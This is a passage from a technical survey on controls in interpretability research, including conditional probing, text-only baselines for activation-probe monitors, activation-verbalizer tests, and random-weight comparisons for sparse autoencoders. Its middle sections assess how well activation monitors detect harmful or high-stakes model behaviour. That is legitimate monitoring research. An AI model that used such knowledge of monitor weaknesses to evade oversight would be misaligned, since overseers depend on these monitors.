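where $\mathrm{Perf}$ is a probe's performance and $B$ is the baseline, for instance the word's vector in layer 0. Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

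$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;R]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

The brackets mean that the probe receives the two vectors end to end, and the zeros stand in for the missing activation. With negative loss as the performance measure, this estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, R)$$

Suppose a language has two equally common tags. For four words in five, the word determines the tag, and for the fifth, either tag is equally likely. Word identity then supplies 0.8 bits per word. Suppose also that a layer records only the correct tags of the ambiguous words, which supplies 0.2 bits per word. Baselined probing gives $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, a negative score for a layer that adds information. Together, the layer and word identity supply 1.0 bits, so conditional probing gives $1.0 - 0.8 = 0.2$, which is what the layer contributes.

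In Pimentel and colleagues' theory, the two approaches agree because an activation that identifies its sentence contains everything in the baseline. But a linear probe may no longer be able to read the word's identity from a deep layer, and then the two approaches give different results.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes and took layer 0 as the baseline. These are the results for ELMo, in bits:

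| Property | Baselined: layer 1 | Baselined: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Parts of speech, fine-grained | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical links | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Hewitt and Liang left open whether layer 1 only seems better for parts of speech because probes can identify words more easily there. In the table, conditioning on the word shrinks the gap between the layers from 0.04 bits to 0.02 for the coarse tags and 0.01 for the fine ones. Word identity therefore accounts for at least half the gap, but layer 1 is still slightly better.

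In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, baselined probing indicated that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information supplied by the word itself decays, while the information not available in layer 0 persists much deeper. Conditional probing also reduced the differences between layers for grammatical links, but it didn't change the pattern across layers for named entities or sentiment.

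These scores measure what context adds to the word. Some of this doesn't depend on training, as the earlier results for the ELMo with random upper layers show.

### When randomising labels equals randomising activations

Zhu and Rudzicz worked out when it makes no difference whether a control changes the labels or the activations. Let $C$ be the random label and $c(R)$ the altered activation. Their derivation requires

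$$p(C \mid R) = p(C) \quad\text{and}\quad p(T \mid c(R)) = p(T)$$

The activations must carry no information about the random labels, and the altered activations must carry no information about the real labels. Either control probe can then do no better than learn how common each label is. If the main probe also fits the real task equally well in both set-ups, the two criteria differ only by terms that depend on the label frequencies.

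Neither of the original controls meets these conditions. Hewitt and Liang's random labels depend on the word, and so does the output of Pimentel and colleagues' control function. The word usually determines the tag. In English, fastText vectors alone reduced the uncertainty about tags from 3.61 bits to 0.39. The equivalence holds for complete shuffles, but it doesn't cover controls that deliberately preserve a suspected shortcut, which are more informative.

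### Probes against classifiers that have only the text

The natural baseline for a monitor that inspects a language model's activations is a classifier with access to the same text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested a very simple one, a standard classifier trained on the same data as the probes. Its inputs were TF-IDF features, which are word counts with less weight on words that occur in many texts. This classifier did much worse than the best probe on the evaluation data, so word frequencies alone can't explain the probe's success.

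The same paper combined probes with language models that judged the text. Many combinations did better than either method alone, although combining the probe with a small prompted model, Gemma-3-1B, did much worse than the probe alone. This comes close to conditional probing with the whole text as the baseline. But two classifiers that make different errors often do better together, whatever their inputs. A fairer control would be to replace the probe with a second text-only classifier and check whether the improvement is as large.

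Differences in training complicate comparisons between activation probes and language models. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), activation probes outperformed three much larger language models at detecting harmful content in preliminary tests. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found that asking the model is a reasonable baseline, and that probes can substantially outperform it with enough training data. The probe's advantage may come from its thousands of labelled examples, since the prompted model has only a description of the task.

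In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) made it possible to separate the two explanations. They built nine tasks about chains of thought and compared linear, attention and SAE probes with a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same labels and with GPT-5.2 judging the text. Most tests used both familiar data and data from a different domain. They scored yes-or-no tasks by multiplying the share of positives classified correctly by the share of negatives classified correctly, so random guessing gives 0.25.

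One task was to predict whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Ivanova and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from each point and kept only points where at least 45 agreed. They also balanced the examples by length, since long chains are more likely to be near their end. When trained on other subjects and tested on maths puzzles, every probe ranked examples well, with an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-5.2 did worse than guessing, and one version answered yes every time. The TF-IDF classifier also did far better than GPT-5.2, so at least part of the signal was in the words and GPT-5.2 failed to use it. The gap between the probes and GPT-5.2 therefore doesn't show that only the activations reveal this information.

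Another task shows how the choice of score can give probes an apparent advantage. Gemma 3 27B received a command it could use to "delete itself", and a user then kept rejecting its answers. The task was to predict whether the next reply would contain the command. Linear and SAE probes scored substantially better than every text-based method. However, the probes' AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold for predicting yes, was similar to that of GPT-5.2 when it gave confidence ratings. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the difference to badly tuned thresholds.

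The result most favourable to activations came from prompts that included an answer attributed to a Stanford professor. The hint was always correct, so a monitor couldn't tell from the answer alone whether Qwen had followed it. On familiar data, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77, TF-IDF 0.65 and the attention probe 0.60. On questions about everyday physical problems, the attention probe scored 0.67, while GPT-5.2 fell to 0.46 and TF-IDF to 0.40. The second test set had 1,196 reasoning chains but only 20 questions, so the ranking is uncertain. A later conference version, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, concludes that no method dominates and that results on familiar data often reflect shortcuts in the dataset.

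The text-only classifier also has to receive all the text that influenced the activations. Ivanova and colleagues warn about tasks that hide the start of a chain of thought. Later activations still contain information about the hidden tokens, so a probe could outperform the classifier just by recovering text that the classifier never received.

### Testing methods that describe activations in words

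Some newer tools use a second language model, called a verbalizer, to describe the first model's activations or answer questions about them. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether such descriptions contain anything beyond the input text. They call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

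The study tested two methods. Patchscopes inserts one activation into the verbalizer's processing and needs no training when the verbalizer is the same model that produced the activation. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions from the activations of a whole text. The questions came from earlier evaluations, such as naming a country's currency when the activations came from a text mentioning the country. The baseline was the same language model, given the text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline both had an average accuracy of 64 per cent, while Patchscopes averaged 38 per cent. With Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 68 per cent, LIT 61 per cent and Patchscopes 27 per cent.

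Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from layer-15 activations and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. The Llama matched or beat LIT on four of the six types of question but scored lower on the two about athletes. For naming an athlete's sport, it scored 76 per cent and LIT scored 83. A verbalizer could therefore have achieved most of its score by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

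Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target model on invented people to rule out general knowledge. In one version of the data, a person's name was a clue to attributes such as nationality, and LIT named the right country 72 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the text-only baseline. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, LIT's score fell to 3 per cent, although the target had been trained on the shuffled facts. The verbalizers' answers fitted the original attributes better than the shuffled ones. With wholly invented names and attributes, both methods scored zero.

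They also did the reverse, teaching invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. LIT answered 12 to 45 per cent of questions correctly, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24 to 50 per cent. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had few possible values, but the verbalizers were still describing facts that the target's activations could not have supplied.

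*Activation Oracles* (2025) trained verbalizers on a much broader mixture of about a million examples. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of these oracles' apparent successes to text inversion, in which the oracle recovers nearby text and paraphrases it. Another confound is that the oracle can answer from its own knowledge.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, designed tests to resist text inversion. One test takes activations from identical tokens that follow different earlier passages and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. An oracle that only names those tokens would fail, but one that recovers the earlier passage could still pass, because that passage also influenced the activations.

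Another test was to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon its current line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It matched the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which answered from the full text, at about 20 activations and beat it at 50. But only the oracle had been trained to answer such questions.

### A baseline that can redo the computation

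Bauer and colleagues tried to correct for this difference by training a copy of the same model on the same objective, giving it all the text up to that point but no activations. The copy performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and were too uncertain of the result to offer it as strong evidence. They also noted that the copy might match the oracle because it can compute the same activations internally when it processes the same text.

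The formula for conditional probing shows what follows if this holds in general. Let the baseline be the full input, $B = X$, and suppose the family $\mathcal{V}$ includes classifiers that can compute $f(X)$ and then do whatever the probe would do with it. Supplying the activation separately makes no difference, so

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid X, R) = 0$$

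In the example with capital letters, the network's third coordinate adds one bit to what a linear probe can extract from the two original coordinates. It adds nothing for a multilayer probe, which can compute the combination itself. The network is the same in both cases, and its later layers may depend entirely on the third coordinate, so a score of zero against the multilayer baseline doesn't show that the activation is unimportant. A positive score against a weak baseline, in turn, may only show that the baseline is weak. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which examines activation monitors for language-model agents, therefore treats a gain over a limited text baseline as "restricted predictive value", not as evidence of a privileged or causal state.

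Bauer and colleagues write that if a text-only copy matched an oracle on every task, the oracle would be no more useful than the copy as a monitor. The oracle could still be used to test whether a particular activation contains a particular piece of information. That test requires withholding the text, since a model that has the text can find the information there.

Oracles could also remain useful for comparing different models. A fact that fine-tuning has put into a model's weights need not appear in the input at all. If a researcher gives the same prompt to several fine-tuned models and asks what each has learned, the label depends on the weights $\theta$ as well as the text. The inequality then becomes

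$$I(T;R) \le I(T; X, \theta)$$

and the activations can carry information that the text lacks. *Activation Oracles* reports this kind of success: the oracles recovered biographical facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had introduced and that the input text didn't mention, even though their training had included no activations from fine-tuned models. A text-only copy of the original model would have no access to those facts. A copy of the fine-tuned model would, so the fair comparison is to ask the fine-tuned model directly, which works only if it answers truthfully.

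## Comparison with untrained and re-randomised models

A text-only baseline leaves out the network entirely. The random-weight control suggested earlier for the "Thursday" latent keeps the network's architecture and input, and removes only the effects of training. If a new probe or SAE fitted to the random-weight network finds the same pattern, the pattern doesn't require the network to be trained, but it may still come from the data, the architecture, or the probe or SAE itself.

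In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a classifier's decision. If randomising the classifier's weights leaves a map looking the same, the map can't explain what the classifier learned.

### Untrained encoders

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) used the control on LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word. They trained probes with one hidden layer to predict parts of speech and supertags. A supertag describes how a word combines with the phrases around it, so it depends on context more than a part of speech does. The data contains 1,327 supertags and 45 parts of speech.

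The table gives the percentage accuracy of probes on the first LSTM layer, trained on all the labelled sentences or a fraction of them. The trained network is a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The baseline gives every word its most frequent tag, regardless of context.

| Labelled sentences | Tags: untrained | Tags: trained | Tags: baseline | Supertags: untrained | Supertags: trained | Supertags: baseline |
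|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.7 | 96.7 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 93.0 | 71.6 |
| 10% | 90.5 | 96.0 | 88.6 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

With all the labels, training the network improves part-of-speech tagging by only 3 points. With 1 per cent of the labels, the untrained network falls below the baseline, while the trained one loses only 2 points. The code lengths for the random ELMo also reflect an untrained network's greater need for labels.

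Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe on the untrained network recovers the neighbouring words from an activation and memorises which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to predict the word a few positions away. Probes on the untrained LSTMs did better than probes on any trained one. Training evidently discards some of the detail about neighbouring words that random weights preserve.

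An earlier study had found that the first layer of translation models is better for tagging than the second. Untrained LSTMs show the same difference (93.7 against 90.5 per cent), so Zhang and Bowman attribute it to the architecture. Training can also make a property harder to read from the model's representations. LSTMs trained to reproduce their input sentence reached at most 93.1 per cent on parts of speech, slightly less than the untrained network.

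### Five versions of Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the control to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They originally titled the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then narrowed the title's claim to automated interpretability scores.

They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

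- the trained model;
- a re-randomised model in which Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix;
- a re-randomised model that keeps the trained embedding and the trained output table, which converts the last activation into token scores;
- the model at step 0, with its actual starting weights before any training;
- a noise-input control, which keeps all the trained weights but replaces the embedding of every token with fresh Gaussian noise, so that "Thursday" gets a different vector each time it occurs.

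They trained a separate TopK SAE on the residual stream at each layer they studied, which in the largest model was every fourth layer. Each SAE had 32 latents firing at a time and 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, or 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. The training data were 100 million tokens of web text.

For each SAE, they scored 100 latents chosen at random. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in new passages make the latent fire. The score is the AUC, so 0.5 is chance.

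In many settings, the SAEs from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise-input control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. A second scoring method, in which Llama judged whole passages, gave similar results.

SAE reconstruction quality was also similar for trained and random models. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with the same settings on Pythia-70M and on a random copy that kept the trained embeddings. The average explained variance was 0.75 for the trained model and 0.71 for the random one.

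The results from the noise-input control and the random networks together suggest that a consistent vector for each token is enough for a high auto-interpretability score. Latents from the random networks, which have these consistent vectors but no trained weights, score well, and randomising the embeddings too made little difference. In the noise-input control, the network keeps its trained weights but tokens have no consistent vectors, and the latents score at chance. This control would be weak evidence on its own, because the noise is also very different from the inputs the network was trained on.

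Heap and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with a billion tokens of SAE training data, with other dictionary sizes and with five random seeds, and the pattern held. In one of these checks, they trained small SAEs on Pythia-1B, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active at a time. These SAEs were clearly worse at reconstruction, but their auto-interpretability scores stayed close to those of the full-sized ones. So besides failing to separate trained networks from random ones, the score also failed to separate good SAEs from poor ones.

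A sample of 100 latents is enough for a reasonable average, but we can't learn much from it about rare kinds of latent. If one in a hundred of the trained model's latents reflected a complicated learned computation, the sample would contain about one such latent, and the average would hardly change.

### Latents that fire on a single token

Heap and colleagues expected the latents themselves to differ even where the average scores did not. To measure this, they took the passages that activate a latent most strongly and added up its activation on each vocabulary item. Let $a(v)$ be the total for item $v$. The token entropy of the latent is

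$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v), \qquad p(v) = \frac{a(v)}{\sum_u a(u)}$$

A latent that fires only on "Thursday" has zero entropy. The entropy rises as the latent's activation spreads more evenly over more tokens.

In the trained models, entropy rises from layer to layer. In the random ones it is generally lower and doesn't rise with depth, so latents in late layers still fire mostly on one or a few tokens. The noise-input control has high entropy throughout because its latents fire on unrelated tokens, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a latent represents an abstract concept.

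Entropy is more informative when combined with the auto-interpretability score. These are some of the latents that Heap and colleagues list for Pythia-6.9B:

| Version | Layer | The latent fires on | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 4 | "black" | 0.096 | 0.993 |
| Trained | 16 | numbers in street addresses | 0.414 | 0.957 |
| Trained | 20 | parts of names such as "Dunham" and "Jolie" | 0.639 | 0.900 |
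| Random, embeddings kept | 16 | "record" | 0.001 | 0.969 |
| Random, embeddings kept | 4 | parts of words such as "Oscar" and "scarred" | 0.347 | 0.620 |
| Noise input | 0 | no clear pattern | 0.556 | 0.503 |

In the random networks, latents with higher entropy generally have lower scores. A latent's explanation works if the latent responds to one word and tends to fail otherwise. The trained model also has latents, like the one for addresses, that fire on many different tokens and still match their explanations. The random networks produced few or none of these, but averaging scores over all latents hides this difference.

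Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had already found this split in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), one of the first large studies of SAEs. They studied the MLP of a one-layer transformer and made a random version of the model by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix. The SAE for the random version had many latents for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers found no sensible interpretation for them.

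The paper's appendix reports that, when Claude predicted activations from written explanations in this experiment, latents from the random network had a higher median score than those from the trained network. Heap and colleagues, however, cite the experiment as one in which auto-interpretability scores separated trained from random networks. The random network's latents fell into two groups, a large one of single-token latents with very high scores and another that scored about as poorly as ordinary neurons. Outside the single-token group, latents from the trained network scored higher.

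A made-up calculation shows how a random network can come out ahead. Suppose single-token latents score 0.95 in both networks, while the rest score 0.80 in the trained network and 0.60 in the random one. If 40 per cent of the trained network's latents are single-token and 80 per cent of the random one's are, the averages are

$$0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.80 = 0.86 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.88$$

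The random network has a better average score even though it is no better in one group and much worse in the other. Scoring the two groups separately, as Bricken and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

Token entropy can also miss a latent's dependence on context. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents in one dictionary that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical text. A latent for "the" in mathematical text has an entropy near zero, the same as a latent for every "the", even though it has to take the surrounding text into account. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy does not directly measure how abstract a latent is. A better measure would be how well the current token alone predicts whether the latent fires.

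### Why a random network keeps sparse structure

Heap and colleagues consider two possible reasons random networks score well. The input may already be a sparse combination of many features, and random weights may preserve this structure. Alternatively, random weights may make the input sparser.

For a single matrix, preservation follows from algebra. Suppose the input is a sum of a few columns of a dictionary $D$, with a sparse list of coefficients $z$ and a little noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

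$$x = Dz + \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The coefficients stay the same, and only the dictionary changes, from $D$ to $WD$. As long as $W$ keeps the dictionary's columns apart and doesn't amplify the noise too much, an SAE can find the same sparse pattern in the output that it would have found in the input.

A real network also has nonlinearities, so Heap and colleagues tested small MLPs with random weights. They generated 512 sparse features, with about five active at a time, packed them into 256 dimensions, and trained SAEs on the vectors before and after the MLP. They compared the results with those for Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. Before the MLP, an SAE needed far less activity to reconstruct the sparse data than the noise. The difference was small after the MLP, because the MLP had made the noise easier to encode as well. Some of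 the sparsity in a random network's activations may therefore come from the architecture, regardless of the data.

The results for word vectors were similar. Pretrained vectors were somewhat easier to encode sparsely than matched noise, though the difference was smaller than for the artificial data. Both became easier to encode after passing through a random MLP.

Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in a transformer. One of their results fits poorly with the idea that layers make any input sparser: reconstruction errors tended to grow from layer to layer in the noise-input control, while they shrank in the other versions. This isn't a direct test of the idea, because the control network has trained weights.

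The toy models also lack a residual stream, which carries each token's vector up through the layers even in a random network and so offers a simpler route. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 items, and the SAE on the largest model has five times as many latents, so it has room for a dictionary vector for every item. The tokeniser also introduces a statistic of the data before any weights are involved. It makes "Thursday" a single unit because the word is frequent in text.

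### Tests in which training shows

Games allow a sharper test, because the rules define properties that a network might represent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies two small transformers, one trained on lists of chess moves and the other on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The networks receive only the moves, so they have to compute the board position from them.

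The researchers defined 768 properties for chess, one for each piece type on each square, and 128 for Othello. They measured the SAEs in two ways.

- Coverage finds the single latent that best detects each property and averages the results over all properties. The measure of detection is the F1 score, which is 1 only if the latent is on exactly when the property holds.
- Board reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find latents that are right at least 95 per cent of the time when they indicate a property. It then uses them to fill in the board in 1,000 other games and scores the result, again with F1.

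The table gives the best results at layer 6 of 8:

| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Training made a large difference here. The moves determine the position, so the random network's activations may well contain the position in some form. But its SAEs, unlike the trained network's, had almost no latents from which the board could be read.

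However, pieces that haven't moved can inflate reconstruction scores. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, notes that probes find little information about the board in layer 1 of the trained chess network, yet reconstruction there reached 0.52 when the score included pieces on their starting squares. Many pieces stay where they started for much of a game, so guessing that they haven't moved is often correct. The comparison with random weights doesn't remove this shortcut, which would require leaving those pieces out of the score.

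Lan and colleagues compared latents from trained and random networks directly. For each latent in an SAE for trained Pythia-70M, they found the latent with the most closely correlated firing in an SAE for the random copy, and discarded weak matches. Then they measured how similar the geometric relations among the matched latents' dictionary vectors were in the two networks. The similarity was very low, even at the same layer. They conclude that the much greater similarities they found between different trained models come from the models' computational structure and can't be due to the sparsity of text alone.

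The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only about 1 per cent of the matches survived the filters. SAEs also vary a good deal when the network stays the same. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same trained Pythia with different random seeds, and their average similarity at matching layers was only 0.376, on a scale where identical SAEs score 1. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30 per cent of latents were shared across seeds for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. The similarity between SAEs from a trained and a random network therefore has to be judged against 0.376, since much of its distance from 1 is unrelated to the network's training.

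Auto-interpretability scores can also be equal when geometric similarity is low. For example, both networks could have a latent for "Thursday", but its vector could be close to those for other weekdays only in the trained network.

### Why the results disagree

Heap and colleagues suggest that model size matters, because the gap between trained and random networks narrowed as their models grew. The clear results from the game networks fit this pattern, since those networks are small (8 layers, with activations of 512 numbers). But the one-layer transformer is even smaller, and there the random network had the higher median score. In the Pythia experiments, dictionary size also grew with model size, so their effects are hard to separate. The extra runs on Pythia-160M suggest that dictionary size is not the main cause, since changing it eightfold did not change how the versions ranked.

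They also suggest that language differs from board games. A word like "serendipitous" is both rare and distinct in meaning, so a method that looks for sparse structure finds meaningful units even in the raw text. A useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

The game experiments don't support this explanation very well. The chess properties are sparse, since a board holds at most 32 pieces and so at most 32 of the 768 properties (about 4 per cent) are true at any time. In Othello, half of the 128 properties are true once the board is full. If sparsity were decisive, random networks should do much better on chess than on Othello, but they do badly on both, and slightly worse on chess.

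A more convincing explanation is that tasks differ in how much the current token reveals about the answer. Karvonen and colleagues took activations only at the token just before white's move. In chess notation, that token is the end of a move number, which reveals nothing about where the pieces are. A latent that responds to a single token is therefore useless for this task, although it would get an excellent auto-interpretability score. Zhang and Bowman's results fit this explanation. With all the labels, training added 3 points for parts of speech, which depend largely on the word itself, and nearly 8 for supertags, which depend more on context.

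The choice of score therefore accounts for more of the disagreement than the choice of network. Even within the one-layer transformer, automatic scores for activations were higher for the random network, while a human rater who didn't know which network each latent came from scored the trained one higher. Part of the human score was for the tokens that a latent makes more likely, and a random network can't do well on that part.

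Work on SAE training also suggests that auto-interpretability scores miss important differences. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on large weights to SAEs for Pythia-70M. Attempts to steer the model by changing a latent then succeeded roughly twice as often, but the average auto-interpretability score hardly changed. Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE, leaving the language model unchanged, and found that these SAEs scored about the same as fully trained ones on several measures.

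A direct test of the token explanation would combine the two designs by comparing a large language model with its re-randomised copy on labelled properties that the current token doesn't reveal, such as whether the text is inside a quotation. If the re-randomised copy still matched the trained model, the explanation would be wrong.

### What makes a random network a fair comparison

"Random weights" can mean several things, and each version isolates a different part of what training did.

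| Random network | What it keeps | What a difference from the trained network reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | the architecture and the actual starting weights | everything that training changed |
| Matched mean and variance | the typical size of the weights in each matrix | how the weights are arranged, and any unusual values |
| Shuffled weights | the exact set of values in each matrix | how the weights are arranged |
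| Kept embeddings | the trained word vectors | what the layers above them learned |
| Matched singular values | how strongly each matrix stretches its various directions | which directions the matrices connect |

Step 0 is the most natural baseline for studying what training did, since it is the same network before training. But training also changes the overall size of the weights, and therefore of the activations. In the Pythia experiments, the re-randomised models resembled the trained ones more closely than the step-0 models did, especially in the total activation of the latents in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the weights is the reason. A difference between step 0 and the trained model may therefore come only from the size of the weights, which few researchers would count as a learned feature.

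A comparison that keeps the trained embeddings and randomises the other layers tests only what training those layers adds. The embeddings already place related words near each other, so the random network still benefits from their training. The untrained contextualiser in Hewitt and Liang's study, which was quite selective, had the same advantage.

A re-randomised matrix can match the original's mean and variance, or even every individual value, and still stretch vectors very differently. Let $W = uv^\top$ be a 512 × 512 matrix in which $u$ and $v$ each contain 256 ones and 256 minus ones. Half of its entries are 1 and half are −1. It stretches vectors along $v$ by a factor of 512 and sends everything at right angles to $v$ to zero. After shuffling, the matrix has the same entries, but it stretches no direction by more than about $2\sqrt{512} \approx 45$ and sends almost nothing to zero.

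These stretching factors are the singular values of the matrix. A researcher can preserve them by writing $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values and $U$ and $V$ are rotations, and replacing only $U$ and $V$ with random rotations. Neither Heap and colleagues nor Bricken and colleagues matched the singular values, which could matter for their results. A matrix that stretches all directions about equally keeps different words distinct, whereas one that stretches a few directions much more than the rest may blur them. The usual random networks may therefore preserve word identity better than a random network with realistic singular values, and so produce more single-token latents.

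No version of the randomised model is right for every purpose. The choice doesn't matter if all versions give the same result, and if the results differ, the difference helps to locate the cause. For example, a pattern that appears when the trained embeddings are kept but disappears when they are randomised depends on those embeddings.

### Random networks also compute

One objection to the whole approach is that a random network still computes something. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that it transforms its input, perhaps by preserving or sharpening sparse structure, and that an SAE might describe this simple computation faithfully. In that case, a good score on a random network would not indicate a flaw in the SAE.

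There is good evidence that random networks can perform useful computations. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) showed that transformers can learn many tasks when only their embeddings are trained and all other weights stay random. The paper also reviews older work on image recognition, in which a simple classifier on top of a random convolutional network performed almost as well as fully trained networks. Reservoir computing, a related approach, deliberately leaves a recurrent network random and trains only the classifier that reads from it.

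The objection is correct, but it changes only what the control measures. The random network shows what the architecture can do with the data before it has learned anything. A researcher who claims that an SAE found learned computation has to show something beyond that. Equal scores on the trained and random networks don't undermine the weaker claim that the SAE describes the activations well.

A latent may therefore be important even if it matches one in a random network. For example, the trained and random versions of a model may both have a latent for "Thursday", even if later layers use it only in the trained version.

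Bricken and colleagues addressed this by looking at how each latent affects the model's output. Their SAE was trained only on the MLP's activations, without access to the weights that turn those activations into predictions. Correlations in the data might explain why a latent fires on certain text, but Bricken and colleagues argue that any sensible effect on the output must be a property of the model. This effect is easy to calculate in a one-layer transformer, since each latent's dictionary vector directly raises or lowers the score of every possible next token.

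They gave Claude an explanation of where a latent fires and asked which tokens the latent should make more likely. Median accuracy was 74 per cent for latents of the trained network and 53 per cent for its neurons, where guessing would give 50 per cent. It was inevitably 50 per cent for the random network, because random output weights have no relation to the meaning of the text. The comparison between latents and neurons is more informative, since both come from the trained network and only the latents had effects that matched their explanations well.

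## Comparison with random dictionaries and altered data

Randomising a network's weights removes the effects of training from its activations. Two other controls keep the trained network. One randomises part of the SAE to test whether its scores depend on a learned dictionary. The other replaces the text or concepts with artificial ones to test whether a result depends on the structure of real language.

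These controls test different null hypotheses. If a random dictionary scores as well as a learned one, the score isn't evidence that the SAE has learned the right directions, but the model may still have learned a great deal. A pattern that also appears with meaningless data doesn't depend on meaning, but it may still come from the model, the architecture or the reading tool.

### Recovering known features

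To test SAEs against known features, Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is a random positive size. About 20 features were active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, with about 20 firing at a time, so their settings matched the data exactly. A feature counted as recovered if some dictionary vector pointed in nearly the same direction.

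When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

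The feature frequencies help explain how reconstruction can be good when recovery is poor. Korznikov and colleagues spread them evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-5.5}$ to $10^{-1.2}$, so the most common fraction $q$ of the features accounts for about $1 - 10^{-4.3q}$ of all activity. For $q = 0.08$ this is 55 per cent. An SAE can therefore miss most features and still capture much of the activity.

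The artificial data are denser than the real activations in the same paper, with one active feature for every five dimensions (20 in 100) rather than one active latent for every 14 (160 in Gemma's 2,304). The artificial features are also independent of one another, unlike those of real text. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best, and the other designs again explained much of the variance but recovered the features poorly. The experiment doesn't establish what share of a language model's features an SAE finds, but it shows that explained variance can't be used to estimate that share.

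### Frozen dictionaries on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 and 131,072 latents, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen-decoder SAE, the dictionary vectors stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- In the frozen-encoder SAE, the directions that determine when each latent fires stay random, while the firing thresholds and the dictionary learn.
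- In the soft-frozen SAE, the dictionary vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

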